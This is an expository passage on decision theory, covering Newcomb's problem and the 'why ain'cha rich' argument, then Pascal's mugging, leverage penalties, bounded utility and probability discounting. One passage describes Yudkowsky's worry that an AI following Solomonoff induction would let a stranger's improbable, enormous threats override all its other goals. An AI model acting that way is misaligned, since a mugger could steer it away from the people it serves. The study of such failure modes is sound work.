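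Lewis gives another explanation of the difference in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He says two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the second box was already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took this moral from Gibbard and Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

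Wells supports this reply with a case in which an observer looks at people's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if he judges that they are blue. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month nearly always gets $1,000,000, and a green-eyed person who takes both nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed person is richer but could have had $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, whereas the green-eyed person could not have done better. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that one-boxers then owe their wealth to that property, just as the blue-eyed person owes theirs to eye colour.

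One-boxers can answer that taking one box, unlike having blue eyes, is something anyone can decide to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about Newcomb's problem, where getting the million only requires taking one box predictably. They also object that causal theorists can't simply call one-boxing irrational, since that is what the two sides disagree about. They think it is reasonable to say that a problem rewards irrationality if the winning theory also gives bad advice elsewhere, as they believe EDT does about smoking, but that this charge can't be the only argument against a new theory.

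Lewis can accept that people have some control over what they do. By the time they choose, though, they can no more change the brain scan than the colour of their eyes, and anyone who takes only an empty box gets nothing. The two-boxer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* likewise says that it is too late to change Omega's preference for irrational people. The philosopher Simon Burgess agrees that it is too late once the predictor has gathered her information. He argues that people who hear about the problem earlier should commit themselves to one box, and that if they don't, they have only themselves to blame.

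Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must at least accept that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. He decided that they need not. Imagine that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT. There are three possibilities:

- If taking one box is irrational, people who take one box can expect the million, which makes taking one box rational.
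- If taking both is irrational, people who take both can expect the million, which makes taking both rational.
- If the options are tied, he never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied.

There could be no predictor known to richly reward a choice that is irrational by EDT, because EDT recommends whichever choice an evidential reasoner knows will be richly rewarded. Lewis concluded that the dispute is a "standoff", since two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

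Evidential reasoners sometimes need Lewis's reply themselves. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that her rival Erica had more money in front of her, and reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. In such a game, evidential reasoners also do worse than people who would leave the $1,000 behind. Wells calculates that they would even pay up to $799,000 not to see inside the second box if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who looks and then takes only the second box, even when it is empty, avoids this cost and ends up richer on average. If wealth proved rationality, evidential reasoners would have to consider that person more rational than themselves.

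### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. They imagine a theory that tells people to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is usually terrible advice, but people who followed it would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them for following it and punished everyone else. They call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes people for how they decide. They consider it fair for payoffs to depend on what people choose, or on what a predictor expects them to choose.

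Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor fills the second box for anyone she expects to take it alone, however they reach that decision. Even the alphabetical chooser gets the million if the options are called "one box" and "two boxes", so a single win proves little about a theory.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a case that fails the fairness test. A demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimal baseline. The demon ignores people's choices, so nobody can escape by choosing differently. The essay presents such cases as a problem for Yudkowsky's method of judging what is rational by who prospers. One way to save the method is to leave unfair problems out of the comparison.

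Fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose a being pays a million dollars to anyone it predicts would take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion case. The payment depends only on predicted choices, but it would go to people who follow FDT and not to typical followers of CDT or EDT. We could exclude payments that depend on what people would do in other problems. But in counterfactual mugging, the prize on heads depends on what the chooser would do on tails. Someone who follows UDT treats heads and tails as parts of one problem, while someone who follows CDT and has seen tails makes a separate decision. A definition of fairness that settled whether this is one problem or two would already favour one side.

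A definition would also have to specify what counts as predicting a choice. If nearly everyone with blue eyes took one box and nearly everyone else took both, an agent could forecast choices accurately from eye colour. An agent who filled the boxes this way would be rewarding both predicted one-boxers and people with blue eyes, and we couldn't tell from the payoffs alone which description to use.

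### Comparing people who had the same chances

Wells proposes a stricter test that compares people's winnings only if they had the same opportunities. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, because one-boxers usually face a full second box and two-boxers an empty one.

An example that passes is a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. The odds are the same for everyone, so those who pay end up poorer because they chose badly.

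Wells then adds a predictor and a light to produce a case against EDT. Once the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the chooser will pay for it, and sets the light as follows:

| | Predictor expects the chooser to take the box for free | Predictor expects the chooser to pay $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Light on or off, by coin toss |
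| Box contains the bill | Light on or off, by coin toss | Light off |

The chooser can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on, an evidential reasoner who pays for the box can be sure it contains the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free is worth about $2,667, because there is a one-third chance that it contains the bill. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667, but taking the box for free is worth −$4,000 because it must then contain the bill. An evidential reasoner who looks will therefore pay $3,000 for a box they could have taken for free, whatever the light shows, and lose $2,000 on average.

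Evidential reasoners can foresee this, so they pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, then take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. Causal reasoners look at the light, take the box for free anyway and gain $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determined what was in everyone's box, so evidential reasoners can't say that the others had better boxes. Wells concludes that this version of the "why ain'cha rich" argument succeeds and counts against EDT. It doesn't count against UDT, since UDT follows the best policy, which is also to look and take the box for free.

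### Why no theory wins every problem

Even a perfect theory of rational choice would not earn the most in every possible problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards people just for using the rival. For any theory, we can imagine a being that gives a million dollars to everyone except the people who follow it.

Those problems are unfair, but excluding them doesn't guarantee that one theory will do best in every fair problem, because the chooser may not know which one they face. Suppose there are two perfect predictors. One follows Nozick's rule, and the other puts the million in the second box only if she expects the chooser to take both. Taking one box earns $1,000,000 from the first predictor and nothing from the second, while taking both earns $1,000 from the first and $1,001,000 from the second. If the chooser can't tell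 the predictors apart, any choice a theory recommends will earn less than the alternative with one of them. A theory can still do well on average across the problems the chooser might face, but that average depends on how probable each problem is.

### Earning less, expecting a loss and losing for certain

We can still ask whether a theory leads people to lose money they could easily have kept. These cases involve three kinds of financial failure, and a defender of the theory can reply differently to each.

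| Failure | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earning less than a rival | Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem | The million was never available |
| Voluntarily accepting an expected loss | Paying $1 for a box that is probably empty | The expected loss comes from the wrong formula |
| Accepting a sure loss over time | Paying $0.20 on Monday to avoid buying a box on Tuesday | Each choice was best at the time |

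Earning less than a rival theory's followers is the weakest evidence against a theory, because those followers may have had better opportunities. A causal reasoner still makes $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, would not pay more than that to play. Someone could even think taking one box is right and still use CDT, because they are so unlikely to meet such a predictor that the expected loss is negligible.

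Accepting an expected loss is more worrying when the agent could have walked away. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer could have kept his dollar whatever the seller had predicted, so he can't say that only irrational people had that option. The seller also has a reason to seek him out. EDT has a similar problem with evidential blackmail.

The buyer can still dispute that he should have expected a loss, because the causal formula gave him an expected gain of at least 50 cents when he bought the box. He can add that someone who would refuse both boxes passes up an easy profit, since the seller usually puts $3 in each for such a person.

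A sure loss is the strongest evidence against a decision theory because its size doesn't depend on how we calculate expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that Dutch books are more convincing for this reason, since causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to define an expectation. The buyer who pays on Monday loses 20 cents no matter how the seller filled the boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have somebody else make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller doesn't know what is in them. This avoids the objection that a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book shouldn't know more than the customer. They also point out that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would pay the 20 cents too, if they knew they would follow CDT on Tuesday. This suggests that the mistake is the purchase on Tuesday, and that paying to avoid it is a sensible precaution.

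Some causal theorists reply that we should judge each decision separately, not the whole sequence. But evidential reasoners can give the same reply about Wells's light. They pay the fee, take the box for free and end up $2,000 worse off than if they had looked and taken it for free, whatever the box contains. They paid because they expected to choose badly after looking, just as the buyer expected to buy a box on Tuesday. Causal theorists who excuse the buyer will find it hard to use Wells's case against EDT.

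Someone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging also accepts a certain loss, but only after learning that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an even chance of winning $10,000, so it is not a Dutch book. The buyer, by contrast, loses money in every case.

### How a predictor might work

All these arguments require a predictor, and one can object that such predictors are impossible or that the stories don't tell us enough about them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered several ways in which Newcomb's predictor might be so successful, in "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977). He argued that the right choice depends on the method:

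| How the predictor succeeds | What the chooser should do |
|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the million from anyone who takes both boxes | Take one box |
| The choice causes the earlier prediction | Take one box |
| The chooser plays many times, and the predictor learns from earlier rounds | Take one box |
| The predictor hypnotises people into making the predicted choice | Take both if possible, but the chooser isn't free to do so |
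| The predictor has been extremely lucky | Take both boxes |
| The predictor is a good psychologist, but the chooser can fool him | Seem like a one-boxer, then take both |

If the predictor's psychology were infallible, Mackie thought that advice would be pointless, because the chooser's character would already have settled the choice.

With the trapdoor, backward causation or repeated play, CDT also recommends one box, because taking both causes the chooser to lose the million. These versions can't decide between CDT and EDT. The lucky predictor can't either, since a chooser who knows that the predictor's record was luck has no evidence that the next forecast will be right. CDT and EDT disagree only when the choice is evidence about the forecast but doesn't affect it. Wolpert and Benford similarly argue that the two sides have different games in mind, and that each is right about its own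 game.

An author can remove the ambiguity by specifying how the predictor works. A chooser who knows only the predictor's record can't, and even a slight suspicion may change what they should do. Suppose a causal reasoner has a credence of c that there is a trapdoor. Taking one box gains them $999,000 if there is one and costs them $1,000 if there isn't, so it is better when:

999,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

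This simplifies to c > 0.001. Dilip Ninan made a similar point in "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem" (2006). He favours taking both boxes, and thinks taking only one is tempting because people can't entirely believe that their choice has no influence.

The objection that predictors are impossible is less convincing, because a problem can have the same structure without a being that has special powers. Lewis (1979) argued that simulation is the best example of a predictive process. We could make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of their situation and see what it does. We could do this before, during or after the choice, and nobody would have to make an actual prediction.

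Another person who thinks like the chooser could take the predictor's place. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is $1,000 better whatever the other twin does, so according to CDT both should defect. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if the other twin is more than 50.05 per cent likely to make the same choice. Perfect twins may not exist, but many people are similar enough for one person's choice to be some evidence of another's.

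Causal theorists might say that someone who really followed CDT would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply by considering a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. A seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly. If a causal reasoner must be unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT, which they find hard to accept.

### What philosophers say about Newcomb's problem

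David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in two PhilPapers surveys. Of the 931 philosophers from 99 departments surveyed in 2009, about 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and about 21 per cent favoured one box. The rest gave other answers, skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

The 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them answered the question about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. The other 714 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with the problem.

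Among philosophers who favoured one side, roughly 60 per cent chose both boxes in 2009 and about 56 per cent in 2020. The drop may be due to the later survey covering many more departments, since the 2020 figure is also roughly 60 per cent in departments comparable to those in the first survey.

Specialists were much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. Gardner's correspondents had preferred one box by more than two to one. Specialists may understand the dominance argument better, people who already find causal reasoning attractive may be more likely to become decision theorists, or students may adopt their teachers' views. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and the sample is small.

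Bourget and Chalmers (2014) suggest that such surveys will be useful to future historians of philosophy. In their report on the 2020 survey, they add that philosophers' opinions might be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but that it is unclear whether philosophy does.

We also can't tell from the answers how many philosophers accept each theory. The question was "one box or two boxes?", so different people may have imagined different predictors on Mackie's list. Some one-boxers may follow EDT and others FDT, and some two-boxers may be evidential theorists who accept Eells's version of the tickle defence. But the philosophers' disagreement is a reason not to be certain about either choice, especially since many of them know the arguments on both sides.

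## Improbable threats with enormous stakes

In Newcomb's problem, even a slight suspicion of a trapdoor can give a causal reasoner enough reason to take one box, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. The same arithmetic applies in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger asks for money and claims that the stakes are so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems reason enough to pay. Causal, evidential and policy-based theories all multiply utilities by probabilities, so switching from one to another doesn't solve the problem.

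### A threat to kill an unimaginable number of people

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers outside it. He threatens to use these powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets the money.

The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. One arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

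3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, is much larger than 3↑↑↑3, which already has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

Yudkowsky's worry concerns Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable. A hypothesis that takes k bits to write as a computer program gets a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, however long the program would take to run. A program for 3↑↑↑↑3 can be very short, because it needs only the number 3, an instruction to multiply and some instructions to repeat earlier steps. Most numbers of that size have no pattern that would allow a short description.

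Suppose, for illustration, that the stranger's story takes 100 bits with one arrow, and that each further arrow takes another 4 bits and so divides the probability by 16:

| People threatened | Prior probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | About 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 3↑↑3, or about 7.6 trillion | 2⁻¹⁰⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻³² | About 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³ | Too many to write out |

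The first two threats are negligible. In the third, multiplying by the probability removes about 32 digits from a number with more digits than anyone could count. A realistic version of the story would need far more than 100 bits, but the extra bits would barely change the result. Yudkowsky points out that even if the probability had a string of zeros after the decimal point as long as the Bible, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

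Yudkowsky presented this as a problem for artificial intelligence. A person would laugh at the stranger, but a machine that followed Solomonoff induction would let such possibilities override all its other goals. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say which principle justified refusing.

One commenter on the post suggested that people who pay will encourage others to threaten them. That is a good reason to refuse a selective blackmailer who predicts well enough, but no imaginable blackmailer predicts well enough when the demand is five dollars and the threatened harm is 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. The harm from attracting more muggers is also tiny compared with the supposed deaths.

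### An offer of a thousand quadrillion happy days

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal values every additional happy day equally, however many he already has. He gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise to return ten times the money. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, which Pascal finds much harder to believe.

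The mugger now says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can magically provide any finite amount of utility. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep whatever promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days:

EU(hand over the wallet) = (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99

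EU(keep the wallet) = 0

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The mugger insists that his powers are finite, and every number in his offer is finite too. Blaise Pascal, by contrast, argued in his wager that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics can reply to Pascal that infinite utilities make no sense, but that reply doesn't work against the mugger.

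The mugger could repeat the offer until Pascal had nothing left. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, adds that the mugger could ask for almost anything, including help with spreading a cult or bombing buildings. The essay compares the deal to a Dutch book, but Pascal isn't certain to lose, since each payment buys a very small chance of an enormous gain. Someone who thinks Pascal was right to pay can therefore say he was merely unlucky.

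### When no option has an expected utility

Bostrom's Pascal can at least compare his two options. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a chooser who takes enough possibilities seriously can't do even that. The chooser faces an unknown environment, which de Blanc represents as a function that turns each input into an output. An input is something the chooser could try, and the output is what would result. The proof makes four assumptions:

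- The chooser has tried only a finite number of inputs.
- The chooser gives some positive credence to every computable function that fits the results so far. A function is computable if a program could work out its value for every input.
- These credences don't fall too fast. Some computable rule assigns a positive number to every program, and the chooser's credence in a hypothesis is never below the number for its program.
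- Utility is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to its size, and it is always at least as large in size as some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of trying a new input k is:

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

Here f is a hypothesis about the environment, p(f) is the chooser's credence in it, and U(f(k)) is the utility of what would happen if the chooser tried k and f were true. An infinite sum converges if its running total approaches a fixed number. De Blanc showed that this sum does not converge, so the expected utility of trying k is undefined.

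The proof starts with a numbered list of all programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n gives for the input k. B overtakes every computable function again and again, however fast that function grows. If a computable function stayed above B for ever, we could write a program that looked up its own number in the list, calculated the function's value there and output the result. B would then be at least as large as the function at that number, which is a contradiction.

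For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the chooser has observed but predicts that k will lead to a utility of size at least B(n). By the third assumption, the chooser's credence in this hypothesis is at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n, infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of at least 1. The sum therefore doesn't converge, because convergence requires the terms to shrink towards zero.

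If paying the mugger and refusing are both untried inputs, neither has an expected utility, so the formula can't rank them and doesn't imply that the chooser should pay. The problem also arises without a mugger, because the hypotheses that cause it are in the sum whether or not anyone mentions them.

The problem also arises when the chooser compares whole policies. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to a chooser who interacts with the environment repeatedly and values sequences of perceptions. If utility is computable and unbounded in both directions, no policy has an expected utility. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this. The chooser could consider fewer hypotheses, use a utility function that no program can compute, or care about things besides their own perceptions. The simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which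 guarantees that the sum converges.

### Bounded utility

If Bostrom's Pascal had a bounded utility function, no promise, however large, could be worth more to him than some fixed amount. If his credence that the mugger will keep the promise is one in 10 quadrillion, he should keep his wallet as long as that limit is below 10 quadrillion times the wallet's value.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal being who reached the limit would have no reason to do anything more. The limit is also hard to set. The essay imagines designing a rational Gandhi who wants to reduce suffering in a human population that may keep growing. If his limit is too high, muggers can exploit him, but if it is too low, he will lose interest before his work is done.

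A limit that utility approaches but never reaches would solve the first problem, since more would always be better. But it makes people very cautious once a lot is at stake. Suppose that saving n people has a utility of n/(n + 10,000). Saving a million people for certain then has a utility of about 0.9901, while a 99 per cent chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth has an expected utility of just under 0.99. A rescuer with this utility function should save the million and let everyone else die. Raising the limit only moves this problem to larger numbers. Some people may still find this result easier to accept than paying the mugger, but they need to believe that additional lives matter less and less.

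### Credences that fall as the stakes rise

Bostrom's Pascal also makes things easy for the mugger by stating his credence before he hears the promise. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares this to a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Pascal goes first, so the mugger can always choose a promise large enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

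Hearing the promise first helps Pascal only if his credence falls fast enough as the promise grows. If his credence halves each time the mugger makes the promise ten times larger, its expected value still grows fivefold.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that someone with the powers the mugger claims would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence against having them. But this evidence doesn't get stronger as the promise grows. If it makes the powers a thousand times less likely, the mugger can offset this by promising a thousand times as much.

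The economist Robin Hanson suggested that your credence in the threat should fall in proportion as the stakes rise. If a stranger could really harm 20 quadrillion people, very few of those people could be in a position to stop him. Before considering any evidence, you should give a credence of about one in 20 quadrillion to being the person whose five dollars decides whether they are harmed. This adjustment, called a leverage penalty, keeps the expected number of lives at stake at about one, whatever number the stranger names.

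Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that such a low credence can make strong evidence useless. Suppose the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who began with a credence of less than one in that number should apparently still believe the offer is bogus. Yudkowsky nevertheless found no better proposal than combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. If the evidence favours the stranger's story by a million to one, the chooser then acts as if about a million lives were at stake, whether the stranger claims to control 3↑↑↑3 lives or many more.

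The penalty also has implausible consequences for ordinary problems. Fixing global warming could affect many billions of future people, so the penalty would require us, according to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, to start out almost certain that humanity can do nothing about it. And because the penalty depends on the number of people affected, it doesn't address Bostrom's offer, where only Pascal would enjoy the happy days. To cover that case, we would have to penalise large amounts of utility as well.

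*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends giving outcomes lower probabilities the larger their stakes. Someone who does this can give a disaster a very low probability even if they can't rule it out. But they still respond to good evidence of a small chance. For example, they can accept that one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of changing the result of an election that affects N people, and vote for that reason.

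Hiller and Hasan show why it is hard to choose how fast the credences should fall. They continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, whose credence that the mugger would deliver x days of bliss is:

P(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The expected gain from any promise is now less than a millionth of a day. The mugger asks Pascal to value the deal without hearing the promise, and Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2ˣ. The expected number of days is then:

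Σ x / (2ˣ × 10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

This sum converges to a tiny number, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger then introduces his boss. She says that whenever he would promise x days, 2ˣ others like him are silently promising the same, and each is as likely as he is to deliver. Pascal must therefore multiply every term by 2ˣ:

Σ x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The terms now rise towards one millionth instead of shrinking to zero, so their sum grows without limit. The first million or so terms add up to about one day, which is what the wallet is worth. Pascal gives the boss's story a credence of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but multiplying the sum by that credence doesn't make it converge.

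Pascal can restore convergence by replacing x + 1,000 in his credence with 2ˣ + 1,000. But he was content with the first function until he heard about the boss, and his only reason for changing it is to avoid paying. If the boss claimed greater powers, Pascal would have to change it again. Hiller and Hasan consider this ad hoc, and prefer to argue that other possible muggers, who might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, cancel out this one.

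De Blanc's theorem shows that the difficulty is general. If Pascal gives some credence to every boss whom a program could describe, no credences that satisfy de Blanc's assumptions will give him a finite expected utility. He could escape by dividing his prior credence in each hypothesis by the utility at stake. Every term would then be small enough for the sum to converge, and the theorem would not apply, because no computable rule could give a positive lower bound for each of his credences. But this is a leverage penalty applied to utility, so strong evidence would again have too little effect.

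### Ignoring very small probabilities

Pascal might instead treat any probability below some threshold as zero, which philosophers call probability discounting. Bradley Monton and Petra Kosonen, among others, have written about it. If the threshold were one in a trillion, Pascal could ignore the mugger no matter what the mugger promised.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) gives a reason for ignoring very small probabilities. Suppose someone could accept one deal every second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of creating an enormous number of happy lives. They would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 0.999999999998. People often justify maximising expected utility by saying that the results average out over many decisions, but one lifetime is far too short for that to happen with these deals.

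The threshold can't be very high, though. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the risk of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

Other people can exploit anyone who ignores probabilities at or below some threshold, however low the threshold is. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes someone who ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less. A friend offers to roll a 20-sided die, paying them a penny if it shows 1 to 19 and collecting an enormous sum from them if it shows 20. The person ignores the chance of a 20 and thinks they can only gain, so they accept and soon lose everything they own. The friend can exploit someone with a lower threshold by using a die with more sides.

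The rule also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Hiller and Hasan's mugger asks Pascal to imagine that the mugger is about to knock him out. The blow might come in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a negligible probability, so Pascal could ignore them one by one and stand still during the attack. If he groups them together as "being knocked out", their combined probability is large enough to count. But he then needs a rule for grouping outcomes, and different groupings may lead to different decisions.

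One way to avoid this is to arrange an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, and ignore only those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold. The result then depends on how good the outcomes are, not on how finely we describe them. But a similar problem arises with how finely we divide decisions. Suppose a factory has a one in two million chance of exploding in any given hour. An engineer with a threshold of one in a million could ignore that risk every hour, even though the chance of an explosion over 60 years is about 23 per cent. She would do better to assess a policy for all 60 years, but she then has to decide how many other decisions, and perhaps how many other factories, the policy should cover.

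### Accepting the mugger's conclusion

The remaining option is to agree that Pascal should pay. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good we could have for certain. Hayden Wilkinson has defended it, and Hiller and Hasan cite him among those who argue that probability discounting is irrational.

Approaching the mugger's offer in small steps shows the appeal of fanaticism. A 99 per cent chance of ten happy days seems better than one happy day for certain. If we reduce that chance by another 1 per cent of itself and increase the prize to 100 days, the gamble seems better again. After 3,666 such steps, the chance is just under one in 10 quadrillion and the prize is 10³⁶⁶⁶ days. If every step is an improvement, and if being better carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than the certain day. Anyone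 who disagrees has to reject a step where the prize becomes ten times larger and the chance falls by only 1 per cent. Someone with a bounded utility function or a probability threshold must reject at least one such step.

Fanatics can add that people have no sense of how large these numbers are, so the feeling that paying is absurd may be unreliable. That defence works best for Bostrom's offer, which has a definite expected utility. But someone willing to consider a promise from the Seventh Dimension has little reason to ignore the hypotheses in de Blanc's proof. If they consider all of those hypotheses and their utility is unbounded, they can't conclude that paying is better than refusing, because neither option has an expected utility.

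### A mugger who uses plausible facts

The mugger in Balfour (2020), *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is harder to dismiss than a stranger from another dimension because he relies partly on claims that his target can look up. He approaches a present-day descendant of Pascal in a pub and shows him published estimates that the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. If humanity survives, about ten quadrillion people could live on it in that time.

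The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the mugger a pint, the brewery can finish the vaccine. Pascal gives a credence of one in a billion to the plague, and one in a million to the rest of the story if the plague is real. The expected number of lives saved is:

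10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10

Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance humanity will die out early for some other reason. That still leaves a tenth of a life in expectation, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days. Balfour's mugger says 200 days, presumably by mistake. Pascal cares equally about everyone, so he buys the pint.

This mugger can't keep raising the stakes, but he doesn't need to. A leverage penalty would limit Pascal's initial credence to about one in ten quadrillion. By the same calculation, the pint could still be worth up to 200 days of life, so the penalty alone doesn't show that Pascal should refuse. Ignoring probabilities below one in a trillion would protect him, and so might a low enough cap on utility.

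The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes will be like this one. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he may pass a diplomatic building, collide with an envoy and wreck a treaty that would have prevented a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he could invent an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, so he may as well treat the risks as equal. The mugger replies that the two stories needn't be equally probable, and that with ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in ten quadrillion amounts to one life in expectation.

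## Whether opposite possible threats cancel

Balfour's Pascal answered the mugger by inventing a second disaster for the other shop. Many people react to improbable threats in the same way. They reason that paying might cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one, so they can ignore both possibilities. To test this reasoning, we need to compare the probability of the harm if the chooser refuses with its probability if they comply.

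### The direction formula

Suppose complying costs c and the threatened harm is H, both measured in utility. Let p be the probability of the harm if the chooser refuses, and q its probability if they comply. Then:

EU(comply) = −c − qH

EU(refuse) = −pH

Complying is better only when:

(p − q)H > c

A mugger mentions only p and leaves the chooser to assume that q is zero. If p and q are equal, the left-hand side is zero however large H is, so the chooser should refuse and save c. If q is larger than p, complying costs c and also makes the harm more likely.

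This formula can be used with every decision theory, but the probabilities mean different things in each. For a causal reasoner, p is the chance that refusing would lead to the harm. For an evidential reasoner, it is the chance of the harm given that the reasoner refuses, and for someone who follows UDT, it is the prior chance of the harm under a policy of refusing.

Take a demand with c = 5 and H = 1,000,000,000, and suppose the chooser gives a credence of one in a million to the agent's having the power to do the harm. An agent with that power will either do what it says and harm people who refuse, or do the reverse and harm people who comply. Let d be the chooser's credence that a powerful agent does what it says. Then p is d millionths and q is (1 − d) millionths, so:

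(p − q)H = 0.000001 × (2d − 1) × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000(2d − 1)

This is more than 5 when d is more than 0.5025. A chooser who thinks the two directions equally likely should refuse, but one who leans towards believing the agent by a single percentage point should comply. If the agent then threatens something a thousand times worse, a far smaller lean is enough:

| Harm threatened (H) | Complying is better when d exceeds | Expected harm that complying prevents if d = 0.51 |
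|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5025 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5000025 | 20,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | 0.5000000025 | 20 million |

The effect is equally large when d is below 0.5 by the same amount. If d is 0.49 and H is 1 billion, complying adds 20 to the expected harm, so the chooser should refuse even if complying is free.

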